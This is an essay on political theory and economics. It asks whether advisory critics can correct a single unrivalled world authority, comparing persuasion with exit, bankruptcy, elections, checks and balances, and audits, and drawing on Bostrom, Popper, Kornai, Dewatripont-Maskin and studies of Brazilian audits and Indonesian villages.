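# Criticism without power: can internal critics correct the errors of an authority they cannot overrule?

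## What it means to criticise without power

Error correction, in politics and organisations, means finding out that a plan or belief is wrong and then changing course. Some of those who prompt the change can hurt whoever made the mistake, as when customers take their money elsewhere, voters dismiss a government or a rival state overtakes a badly run one. Others, such as advisers, auditors and dissenting officials, can only talk. Political theorists, economists and writers on the long-term future disagree about how much criticism achieves without power. The question matters most for an authority with no rival anywhere, because all its critics live inside it and it alone decides what to do with their advice.

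In an invented case, a single authority governs the whole world, and no state, company or movement can challenge it. It plans to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for several decades. The planners rely on a climate model that predicts the spraying will barely affect the Asian monsoon. The authority also has a review unit of scientists who look for mistakes in large plans. They test the model against old rainfall records and find that it is badly wrong for the years after big volcanic eruptions, when the air was full of similar particles. They conclude that the programme rests on a false model and could deprive hundreds of millions of people of their summer rain. They send a written report of their findings to those in charge.

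Suppose they are right. Up to five steps lie between the mistake and its repair:

1. Someone detects the error. The reviewers do this when they check the model against the records.
2. The report reaches the center, the top-level decision process that has the last word.
3. The center accepts the report and stops believing the model.
4. The action changes: the center cancels the spraying, shrinks it or redesigns it.
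5. If the center keeps making such mistakes, someone replaces the decider.

The reviewers are internal critics, people inside a system whose job is to find errors in the center's plans or beliefs (a department or software could do the same job). They can take the first step themselves, and the second if nobody between them and the top withholds the report. After that, their criticism is only advisory, meaning the center may accept or discard it. Even the first two steps depend on the center's goodwill, because it pays the reviewers, appoints their head and controls the data they see.

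The center can also accept a criticism without acting on it, or be made to act without accepting it. It might believe every word of the report and still spray because its leaders have staked their reputations on the programme. Or it might believe none of the report but have to stop because a court forbids the flights or the only manufacturer of the particles refuses to deliver. Enforcement is whatever makes a correction happen even when the party in error remains unpersuaded. Binding power is the ability to stop, change or replace a decision or a decision-maker without the center's agreement. A critic who has it can therefore skip the third step, which an advisory critic has to get through every time.

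### An authority with nobody beside it

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to an authority like the one in the example, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

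The definition of a singleton is wide enough to cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government, in which everyone follows and enforces one moral code. He adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. The definition therefore doesn't rule out review units, newspapers or parliaments.

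People might want such an authority for good reasons. Bostrom's main one is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may fail to solve. Cooling the planet looks like another such problem, since separate states might well fight over how much to spray. The drawback is that everyone depends on a single authority. When a single state ruins itself, Bostrom writes, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene; some of its people may emigrate; foreign technology may seep in; and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. People living under a bad singleton would have none of these protections.

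If a country in a divided world sprayed because of a false model, neighbours whose harvests had failed would soon complain, and they could cut off its trade. Scientists elsewhere would be running other models with separate funding. The world authority has no neighbours and no independently funded scientists to challenge it. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard, but it could presumably reverse that choice later.

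The power to prevent internal threats need not rule out every critic with power of its own. The voters of a world republic could dismiss its government and the singleton would survive, because the supreme agency there is the whole constitutional order, and the cabinet only works under it. The reviewers could take their monsoon report to those voters. Their difficulty is with whoever holds final authority and cannot lose it, whether that is a dictator, a machine or an electorate that has made up its mind.

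### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, divided people's active responses to a disappointing organisation into exit, which means leaving or taking one's business elsewhere, and voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improving matters. He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

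One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who described the Nambikuara of central Brazil. If a chief demanded too much, or failed to find food when it was scarce, families left and joined another band that they believed was better run. The chief's band shrank without anyone having to convince him of anything.

Advisory criticism is a narrow kind of voice. Hirschman's term covers the whole political process, and a member who complains can often also vote or leave, as the people listening know. The reviewers can only complain. Exit is missing from a singleton almost by definition, since Bostrom would not count a world government as one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Hirschman observed that voice tends to contribute little where people can easily leave. In a singleton, where they cannot, any correction has to come through voice.

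### Can good criticism do the work alone?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reason for thinking that internal critics cannot correct the errors of an authority they have no power to overrule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He wanted them to ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In an earlier wording, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* takes from his 1945 book, he asked how we can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage.

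Popper argued that any ruler may err, that no method of selection reliably prevents this, and that dismissal by majority vote works whether or not the ruler sees the mistake. He did not think that voters make especially good critics, and he declined to claim even that the majority is usually right. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, he also argued that a government that people can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and that it loses this incentive once it knows they cannot easily do so. If that is right, the power to dismiss makes a ruler more attentive long before anyone uses it.

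The physicist David Deutsch extended the test from rulers to policies. Thousand Nations' blog post *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011) reproduces the central passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch would judge a system of government by its ability to remove bad leaders and bad policies that are already in place, not by any supposed ability to choose good ones. Elsewhere in the book, in lines quoted in Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, he applies the same standard to institutions, plans and ways of life, so it also covers the spraying programme.

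Deutsch wants it to be easy to detect that a leader or policy is bad and to persuade others, rather than the ruler, of this. In a democracy the reviewers could take their case to voters, legislators or judges, most of whom had no hand in the climate model. Under the world authority, only the body that adopted the model can act on their report. Deutsch also warns that once people believe the right rulers are in charge, opposition to them looks like opposition to what is right. An authority that owes its position to its supposed wisdom may be especially prone to seeing its critics this way.

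Popper also worried about the size of planned changes to society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that larger changes have more unexpected effects, and that authoritarian planners, being hostile to public criticism, cut themselves off from the feedback they need. He preferred to reform one institution at a time and watch what happened. His worry applies well enough to spraying the atmosphere, since there is no second, unsprayed atmosphere for comparison.

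The opposing view is older. Plato held that the best should rule, and if possible the single best person, alone. The philosopher kings of his *Republic* were to have knowledge that would keep them incorruptible and hold off the city's decay. A more modest version requires only a capable ruler that wants to get things right, not one with perfect knowledge. Its argument is roughly that the world authority wants its programme to work, and if the model is false, the programme will fail by the authority's own standards. The authority therefore has every reason to read a sound report on the model and change course. A formal result in decision theory, about the value of information to an ideal decision-maker, points the same way. On this view, giving the reviewers a veto would add nothing when they are right, because the authority would have listened anyway, and would let them block a sound programme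 when they are wrong.

Bostrom comes close to this position. He says it is a mistake to assume that a singleton must be rigid and unimaginative in the way people associate with large bureaucracies. A superintelligent one might even use evolutionary algorithms and other means to increase its own internal diversity, if that helped it reach its goals. But he says only that some possible singletons would be like this and others might not, which leaves open how anyone would tell which sort they had.

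The view can be defended well against Popper's point about incentives. Elections give rulers a reason to care about results when they might otherwise care about staying rich or in office. A center that already cares about results does not need that reason, and the failures of past dictators who cared about other things are weak evidence against it. Popper's point about fallibility is harder to answer, because the center can judge whether a report is sound only by using the beliefs it already has. If the planners trusted the model because they thought the old rainfall records were worthless, they will also think a report built on those records is worthless. A sincere wish to be right does not help much when the same false belief caused the mistake and affects how the criticism is judged. Voters and judges may hold that false belief too, though, and the power to dismiss a government would not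 correct it.

Much therefore depends on facts about how often rulers ignore good advice from bad motives, how often they do so from honest misjudgment, and how reliable the critics are who would hold the power instead. Popper also had an objection that these facts could not settle. He wrote that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility. That objection would apply even to a dictator who never made a mistake, so it doesn't bear on whether advice can correct one who does.

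### Three powers a critic may lack

So far, "power" has meant several things. One is power over the decision, such as a court's power to forbid the flights or the veto a review unit might have. This power can block a mistaken plan, but it leaves the same people, who may still believe the same model, free to draw up the next one.

Power over the decider is the ability to remove the people who make the decision, and it is the power Popper chiefly had in mind. Removing them does not guarantee that their policy ends. The blogger at A Thousand Nations, commenting on Deutsch's argument, calls democracy very good at removing bad leaders and terrible at removing bad policies. New leaders might inherit the aircraft, the contracts and the model, and continue spraying.

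Whoever can withhold money, labour or materials has power over resources. They can use this power without judging the climate model or even knowing about it. If a manufacturer stops delivering particles, the flights will be grounded, whether its reason is the report or the authority's late payments.

Different people can hold these powers. In *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, Kuypers (2026) restates Popper's test as a demand that bad decision-makers should be easy to replace. In a competitive industry, he writes, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and customers and employees can go to another firm. In a nationalised industry with a single provider, he argues, customers have nowhere to go, and voters know too little about the management to choose a better one. He gives no figures for this, and his general preference for private provision is open to dispute. His treatment of the family is closer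 to the case of the singleton. Children can hardly replace their parents, and Kuypers infers that parents should use their authority with great restraint and involve the children in decisions as much as possible. That may be sound advice for a world authority too, but the authority would again be free to ignore it.

The review unit in the example has none of these powers. Its members cannot ground an aircraft, dismiss a minister or withhold the budget. They could resign in protest, but the authority would presumably replace them.

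## How exit and bankruptcy correct errors without persuading anyone

In a market economy, customers and lenders can end a mistaken plan by taking their money elsewhere, and they don't have to tell anyone why.

The chief executive of a hypothetical bus manufacturer is sure that cities will keep buying diesel buses, but they have started to order electric ones from other makers. As sales fall, the company borrows to cover its losses. After looking at the accounts, the bank declines to renew the loan, and the company can no longer pay its suppliers. A court appoints an administrator, who sells the factory to a maker of electric buses to repay what debts she can. The new owner hires half the welders. The chief executive may believe for the rest of his life that diesel was the right choice and that the cities were following a fashion.

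This process needs only the last two of the five steps from a mistake to its repair. Nobody at the company has to detect the error, report it to the top or accept it. The cities only have to prefer another bus, and they need no opinion on what the company got wrong. Production of diesel buses stops at the same moment the chief executive loses control of the factory. The same welders now use the same steel to build buses that people want, and this would happen even if no manager in the industry changed his mind.

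Losing customers is not enough to close a company, though. A rich enough owner could keep it building unwanted buses for decades. It closes when everyone who could cover its losses prefers not to.

### Selection without understanding

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that the process works even when successful firms have no idea why they succeed. He objected to the assumption, found in textbooks of his day, that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. Nobody facing an uncertain future can do this, he said, because each course of action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average return and another a narrower spread, it makes no sense to ask which one maximizes profit. Alchian proposed looking at results instead. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses,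 whatever their reasons for acting as they did. The survivors need not even be good at their business, as long as their actual competitors are worse.

In his best-known illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the travellers still moving will soon be on that road. An onlooker might well praise them for their foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, some of the travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

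Alchian also gave a less fanciful example, about wages. Suppose real wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour relative to machinery will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the industry will end up with less labour per machine. A researcher who asked managers what they believed would learn little about whether the industry had adapted.

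Alchian thought that real managers copy what seems to have worked for others, from price mark-ups to accounting ratios, and that some of them hit on improvements by copying badly. He used travellers who choose at random to show how much would still work without any foresight. The process still needs variety, because the survivors can only come from among the actions that people tried. If no traveller had picked the road with petrol, they would all have come to a halt.

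### How much improvement comes from closures

Alchian offered a theory but no measurements. Economists usually split an industry's productivity growth into four parts: improvement within surviving firms, shifts of market share among them, the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. A made-up industry with three firms shows how the arithmetic works. Firm A survives, firm B closes and firm C opens. Each firm's share is its fraction of all hours worked in the industry.

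| Firm | Share before | Output per hour before | Share after | Output per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12 | 60% | 13 |
| B | 50% | 8 | none | none |
| C | none | none | 40% | 14 |
| Industry average | | 10 | | 13.4 |

Average output per hour has risen by 3.4, which breaks down as follows:

- Improvement within A, at its old share: 0.5 × (13 − 12) = 0.5
- Growth in A's share, measured against the old average: 0.1 × (13 − 10) = 0.3
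- Entry of C, which is better than the old average: 0.4 × (14 − 10) = 1.6
- Exit of B, which was worse than the old average: 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1.0

Entry and exit together account for 2.6 of the 3.4, or about three quarters. A's improvement is the only learning inside a firm visible in the figures, and B's manager may have learned nothing.

In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, the economists Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used data on individual shops to trace the sources of labour productivity growth in American retail during the 1990s, a decade of new technology and heavy restructuring in the trade. Virtually all of the growth came from more productive shops opening and displacing much less productive ones that closed. Shops that stayed open throughout contributed almost nothing on balance.

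This is good evidence that shops do not close at random. If they did, those that closed would on average be as productive as the rest, and their exit would add nothing to growth. The finding is weaker evidence about bankruptcy, because a branch shut by its chain also counts as an exit, and the head office may have made that decision after reading a critical report. However, the low-productivity exits that Foster and colleagues identify are single-unit businesses, where closing the shop closes the firm. Labour productivity is also an imperfect sign of who was mistaken, because it rises when a shop buys more equipment for each worker.

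Retail in the 1990s may be an extreme case too. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that the contribution of such reallocation varies between industries and over the business cycle, and depends somewhat on how one measures it. (In the example above, using A's new share for the first item would raise it to 0.6 and lower the second to 0.2.) They also found that entry and exit contribute more over longer periods, because selection and learning have more time to work. An industry that seems to correct itself slowly from year to year can therefore change a great deal in a decade.

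### Why a single center keeps paying

If one authority controls the bus factory, the cities that buy its buses and the bank, the cities take the buses that the plan allots to them, and the treasury covers any losses the factory makes. The factory will close only if the authority concludes that it should, so someone has to persuade the authority, which bankruptcy made unnecessary.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw this as a general condition of socialist economies and called it the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must live on what it earns and what it can borrow on its merits, and has to close when it can't. The constraint is soft if the firm can count on someone else to cover its losses. According to the summary of Kornai's 1979 and 1980 work in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), socialist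 firms knew that the state would pay, so they gave little weight to profit, and inefficient enterprises multiplied. Economists continued to study the problem after most planned economies had gone, including in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003).

Most explanations of the soft budget constraint were political, based on a government's fear of the unemployment that follows a closure or the cost of moving people elsewhere. Dewatripont and Maskin accepted these but added an economic reason that applies even to a funder that cares only about its return. Suppose a project needs 1 unit of money now and 1 later, and returns 1.5 when complete. It loses 0.5 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the funder has spent the first unit, spending another brings in 1.5. A sensible funder therefore finishes the project, because stopping would lose 1 and finishing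 loses only 0.5.

Their model turns this into an account of why bad projects begin at all:

1. An entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. Her project is either quick, in which case it makes a profit after one period, or slow, in which case it needs a second unit and a second period. She knows which it is and the bank doesn't.
2. The bank lends, because enough applicants have quick projects.
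3. After the money has gone, the bank learns that this project is slow.
4. The bank compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 0.5 and lends again.
5. Other entrepreneurs with slow projects see what happened, and they apply too.

The last step depends on the entrepreneur's private benefits, such as perquisites and a better reputation, which are worth her trouble only if the project runs to the end. If she expected the bank to stop funding it after one period, she would not apply. The bank would therefore like to announce that it never lends twice, but nobody would believe it, because once a project needed a second loan, both sides would gain by abandoning that rule. Threatening her with prison may not help either, because the bank may need her to finish the project.

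### How a second lender makes refusal believable

If the first bank instead has only one unit to lend, the entrepreneur must get the second from another bank, which has not watched the project and can't tell how well the first bank supervised it. According to Dewatripont and Maskin, this is enough to change the outcome.

An example with invented numbers, which keeps the return of 1.5, shows why. A finished slow project sells for either 4 or nothing. If the first bank supervises closely, which costs it 1.7, the chance of selling for 4 is 80%. The expected sale price is then 3.2, or 1.5 after the cost of supervision. Without close supervision, the chance falls to 20% and the expected price to 0.8. A single bank that owned all the capital would pay for the second period and supervise closely, since 1.5 is more than the second period's cost of 1.

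With two banks, the second must get its unit back on average. If it trusted the first bank to supervise, it would ask for 1.25 from a successful sale, because 80% of 1.25 is 1. That would leave the first bank with 2.75. The first bank would then expect 0.5 if it supervised (80% of 2.75, less the cost of 1.7) and 0.55 if it did not (20% of 2.75), so it would not supervise. The second bank can work this out and must therefore assume a 20% chance of success. To break even, it would need 5 from a sale that can bring in at most 4, so it refuses to lend.

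The general result follows the same pattern. A finished slow project is worth Π₁, after the cost of supervision, when one bank provides all the money, and Π₂ when a second bank has to join. Π₂ is always smaller, because the first bank has to share the gain from its own effort and so makes less effort. The two systems choose different projects exactly when Π₁ > 1 > Π₂. In that range, a single bank finances both quick and slow projects, while with two banks only quick ones go ahead. Both banks do what pays, without needing to be stern, and an entrepreneur with a slow project does not seek funding because she knows they will act this way.

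In a fuller version of the model, many small investors can pool their money into banks of any size. In the same range, a bank that keeps enough in reserve to lend twice attracts the slow projects. Small banks avoid those projects and can offer better terms to everyone else, so they drive large banks out. Dewatripont and Maskin note that this depends on how much a bank has available to lend, not on its total assets. A central authority has a soft budget constraint because it is too liquid, and it can even print money to rescue a project.

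In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, good intentions make things worse. A center that cares about everyone's welfare counts the entrepreneur's private benefits along with its own return. Suppose that finishing a project costs 1, returns 0.8 to the center and is worth 0.3 to the entrepreneur. A bank that wanted only profit would stop, but the benevolent center would finish the project because the total benefit of 1.1 exceeds the cost. Good information is therefore not enough for a center that wants good results. This center learns the truth about the project and cares about the right things, but still ends up with projects that it would rather not have started.

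A fair objection to that view is that the entrepreneur in the model knows her project is slow and hides it. If the people proposing projects shared the center's aims and told it what they knew, slow projects would be rejected at the start, and the center would not need to make threats. A second bank also does little to help with honest mistakes. An entrepreneur who believes her slow project is quick will apply under either system. A single bank then loses 0.5 on her project, while with two banks the loss is 1, because nobody pays to finish it. The model therefore shows why a single funder has trouble deterring people who exploit it, but it gives no reason to think that several funders would be better at judging whether a project is sound, since all its banks are alike.

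Dispersed banks can be soft too. If Π₂ is also above 1, they finish slow projects, and larger banks win the business because they supervise better. If entrepreneurs gain even from a project that the bank cuts short, the threat of termination deters none of them. Dewatripont and Maskin treat soft budget constraints as normal and hard ones as what needs explaining. They don't estimate how often real projects fall in the range where dispersal helps, and they admit that they idealise how well information flows inside a central hierarchy.

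### What selection gets wrong

Markets also close sound firms and spare badly run ones. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss is back level with the other. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years. The leaders in those games would be ahead only by luck. A company's survival for a century therefore doesn't prove good judgment unless one knows how many companies started out and what risks they took. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the bold and lucky rather than the careful.

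Sound plans can fail because they take a long time. In the last part of their paper, Dewatripont and Maskin gave good entrepreneurs a choice between a quick project with a modest profit and a two-period project with a large one. Halfway through, a bank can't tell the good long project from a bad slow one. If small banks suspect that any unfinished project is bad, they refuse the second loan. Good entrepreneurs expect this and choose quick projects, so only bad projects are left unfinished, which confirms the banks' suspicion. The economy can get stuck this way even if nearly all its entrepreneurs are good. With large banks that can afford to wait, a second outcome is possible, in which good entrepreneurs choose the long projects. When those are profitable enough, this outcome is better for everybody. Dewatripont and Maskin thought that their model, though highly stylised, fitted the contrast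 people then drew between short-sighted British and American finance and more patient German and Japanese finance. A single patient funder may well have the advantage in any undertaking that pays off only after decades.

Selection also needs many independent trials. Suppose each firm in an industry has a 10% chance of hitting on the right design. If twenty firms choose separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. If all twenty rely on the same consultant's forecast, the chance drops back to 10%, because they succeed or fail together. Alchian's account suggests that this will often happen. Managers who can't tell what will work copy whatever worked last, partly because nobody will blame them for following the usual rules. A change in conditions may then affect all of them at once. For a single firm, Alchian wrote, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." Trial and error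 doesn't help the firm much in a changing world, because it can't compare this year's result with what another choice would have brought.

Exit and bankruptcy also select for what makes money, which can differ from what is true or good. A factory that poisons a river loses no customers if its customers live upstream. It may even drive out a cleaner competitor whose costs are higher.

Bankruptcy comes too late to correct some errors. Closing a firm repairs the damage only if other firms, and the people they serve, are unharmed. When the bus company failed, another company was there to take over the factory. But if a private company had sprayed the upper atmosphere because of the false climate model, its bankruptcy would not have restored the monsoon, and its wiser competitors would have been harmed too. For errors like this, a critic who is right beforehand is more useful than any number of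 bankruptcies afterwards. A market has no advantage over a central authority here, except perhaps that more people would have had to agree to pay for the spraying.

### One firm, one lender and nowhere to go

An authority with no rival lacks most of these mechanisms. It pays for its projects out of taxes, taxpayers can't leave, and no second bank can refuse a failing programme its next instalment. Losses still occur, since printing money doesn't produce steel or rain, and a run of bad projects would leave the whole world poorer. But in a market the loss also transfers the factory to new owners, whereas here the same people keep it. The center learns of the loss from a report, which it may explain away like any other advisory criticism.

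The center's own interest would still stop some projects. If finishing costs 1 and returns 0.8, a single funder that cares only about its return will stop, just as a dispersed market would. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a problem with projects that are worth finishing but were never worth starting. If the reviewers are right, the spraying programme is not one of these, because every further year of it puts the summer rain at risk. The center would then want to stop however much it had already spent, even if no banker refused it money, but only if it believed the reviewers' report.

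It could also run experiments. Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself would supply some of the variety that Alchian thought indispensable. Provinces might try different schools or ways of building houses, and copy whichever did best. This could work well wherever a trial can stay small. But the center would decide which trials to allow and what counts as doing best, and the false belief that led it to choose the wrong houses might also lead it to misread the results. Letting people move freely between provinces would solve part of this problem, because empty houses are hard to explain away. The center would have to allow those moves, and to refrain from paying for the houses people had left.

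The model also suggests that, if ready money makes a funder soft, the center could divide its wealth among separate funds, each too small to rescue its own failures and unable to see how well the others had supervised. A manager with a poor project might then hesitate to apply. But the funds would deter her only while she believed that the center would not top them up, and once a half-built project needed just one more unit to return 1.5, topping them up would be sensible.

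## How electoral defeat and rival power correct errors and get critics heard

A government that wastes money can cover the loss with taxes, so it does not go bankrupt as a bus company would. But voters can remove it from office, and other people may be able to stop what it is doing before then.

Suppose one country in a divided world adopts the spraying programme because of the false monsoon model. Its voters can remove the government at the next election, or its parliament can do so sooner with a vote of no confidence. But in an election, each voter has only one vote to judge the government's whole record, including pensions and schools as well as the spraying, so the government might survive because people like its pensions.

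A court, a second chamber of parliament or a neighbouring state can act on the programme itself. A judge could forbid the flights in the first week, which matters a great deal when the damage would be permanent. But judges usually rule on whether a government has followed the law, and a lawful programme can rest on a false model. A neighbour that fears for its harvests can close its airspace without making a legal argument. Any of them might also be wrong about the monsoon and block a beneficial programme, leaving people to suffer heat that the spraying would have prevented.

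### Why Madison distrusted written limits

James Madison argued in 1788 that a power to block is worth little if nobody has a reason to use it. In *Federalist* No. 48, one of his essays supporting the proposed American constitution, he asked whether it was enough to write down the limits of each branch of government. He called such limits "parchment barriers" and thought they had already proved weak in the states. Virginia's constitution required the legislature, the executive and the courts to keep to their own business, but Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, to show that its legislature had decided many matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an elected council had inspected the legislature's conduct and found many breaches of the constitution.

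Madison's remedy, in Federalist No. 51, was to give the officials of each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives to resist encroachments of the others". The means include a veto and a salary the other branches do not control. The motive comes from tying an official's ambition to the rights of the office, so that a senator who defends the Senate also defends his own importance. This system did not require the senator to be virtuous or the president to agree with him. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government and these arrangements as an extra precaution.

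The review unit lacks the means to resist the center, and probably the motive too, since an ambitious reviewer is likely to rise faster by approving plans than by opposing them. A rule that the center "must take account of" the unit's reports would be a written limit that the unit could not enforce.

The motive Madison relied on can also fail. If one party controls both the legislature and the presidency, an ambitious legislator may gain more by helping the president than by resisting him. Madison also wanted to stop one branch from taking over another's powers, not to correct mistakes about the climate. A senator who wants to humiliate the president has a motive to resist his sound plans as well as his bad ones.

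### What voters did with an auditor's report

A lottery in Brazil let economists measure how much the power to dismiss achieves with and without good information. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities at random and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. A team of ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, examining accounts, visiting building sites and listening to complaints. The government sent their reports to prosecutors and the local legislature, and released summaries to the media. In one town in Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had given the mayor and his family an apartment.

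Local elections took place in October 2004, while the audit programme was under way. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared 205 municipalities audited before the election with 168 audited afterwards. All had first-term mayors who could stand again, and the two groups were much alike because a lottery set the order of the audits. The later audits also showed how corrupt the second group of mayors had been at the time of the vote, so the economists could compare mayors who were equally corrupt but differed in whether their voters had a report. They measured corruption by counting rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated invoices.

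Where voters had no report, about 40% of the mayors won re-election, almost regardless of what auditors later found. Where voters had a report, about 53% of the mayors with no violations won, but only about 20% of those with three. After adjusting for other differences, Ferraz and Finan estimated that publication lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if the report listed two violations and by almost 14 if it listed three. Local radio strengthened the effect of both good and bad reports. In places with one AM station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance by 11 points, and a clean report raised it by 17.

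The main estimate leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations and is significant only at the 10% level. Including them cuts the estimate by nearly half, and it is no longer significant. The audits had no detectable average effect on re-election across all mayors, clean and corrupt, though Ferraz and Finan point out that this is likely if good reports help some mayors while bad ones hurt others.

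Both groups of voters could dismiss their mayor, but they seem to have used that power against corruption only where an auditor had told them about it. The power therefore depended on critics at least as much as the reverse. The auditors never had to convince a mayor that he had done wrong.

Fraud may be easy for voters to judge, since nobody defends accepting an apartment from a contractor. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often punish governments for bad luck. After sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, Achen and Bartels estimated, President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November fell about three percentage points short of what it would otherwise have been in the beach counties. They also argued that voters reward a president for income growth shortly before an election and largely forget what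 happened earlier in the term.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed the first claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected records of every known fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and they showed that a similar effect could easily appear where there had been no attacks.

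Their reply refutes a striking example but does not answer the complaint about short memories, which is more serious for the spraying programme. Voters might enjoy the cooler summers within one term and mistake the first failed monsoon for an ordinary drought. They might also vote out a government with a good model because an ordinary drought happened to come in an election year.

### What prosecutors added

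Corrupt mayors can face legal action as well as defeat at the polls. The Brazilian lotteries selected some municipalities for audit a second time. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared these with municipalities being audited for the first time, and found about 8% less corruption in those audited before. A past audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, by 20%.

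Corruption may have fallen because voters replaced bad mayors with better ones, because mayors feared the voters, or because they feared prosecution. Avis and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a model of mayors who weigh what they can steal against the risks to their career and liberty. They estimate that fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences accounts for 72% of the fall. The raw comparisons support this. Corruption was about 13% lower where the same mayor had already been audited that term, with no election in between. Second-term mayors, who could not stand again, responded about as much as first-term mayors.

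The figure of 72% depends on the form of the model, and the economists warn that large standard errors make some of their comparisons imprecise. For example, they estimate the effect of better mayors winning re-election at only about 2 percentage points, but an effect as large as 15 points is also consistent with the data. A safer conclusion is that legal penalties probably mattered more than electoral ones.

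The threat of an audit could also reduce waste and corruption without an audit. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the audit office told 120 municipalities that it would inspect 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The share of contracts that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Like a coming election or a possible lawsuit, the threat of an audit makes advice riskier to ignore. A municipal lawyer can't punish the mayor, but the mayor is more likely to listen to his warning against a rigged contract when auditors may visit next year.

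Audits did not measurably reduce mismanagement, such as badly kept documents or medical supplies stored in the wrong conditions. This may be because nobody prosecuted it, as Avis and colleagues found no link between mismanagement and later legal action. But it also fits the view that punishment deters people who know they are doing wrong and does little to correct those who are mistaken or incompetent. If so, the Brazilian results are better evidence about greedy rulers than about a center that sincerely trusts a bad climate model.

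### Villagers' meetings and government audits

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment comparing advice with enforcement in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others he encouraged ordinary villagers to attend the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in some of these he also handed out anonymous comment forms. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the officials claimed to have spent.

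According to the summary by Avis and colleagues, about 24% of the reported spending was missing, and making an audit certain reduced this by 8 percentage points. Wider participation had little effect on average. It helped only where villagers had a personal stake in speaking up and local elites could not take over the meetings.

This is probably the most direct evidence that watching and complaining achieve less than the prospect of an official inspection. But it does not isolate the effect of enforcement. Auditors are better than villagers at spotting a road with too little gravel, so the audits supplied better information as well as a bigger threat. The people the villagers criticised also had much to gain from ignoring them.

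In both countries a higher authority inspected a lower one, and the national government could frighten village officials in Indonesia and mayors in Brazil. A world government could use the same methods on its provinces, perhaps very effectively. The experiments don't show how anyone could use them on the world government itself, since there would be no higher office to send auditors or prosecutors.

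### When a government yields to a complaint

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, used game theory to work out when a government gives way to a complaint. They turned Hirschman's ideas about leaving and speaking up into a game between a government and one citizen. The government has already taken something worth 1 from her, and play then goes as follows:

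1. The citizen leaves, complains, or stays and says nothing. Complaining costs her *c*.
2. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her.
3. If it ignores her, she leaves or stays.

Leaving is worth *E* to her, and staying without the benefit is worth 0. The government gains *L* if she stays, plus the 1 if it keeps what it took. Leaving here includes emigrating, moving savings, working less or voting for another party.

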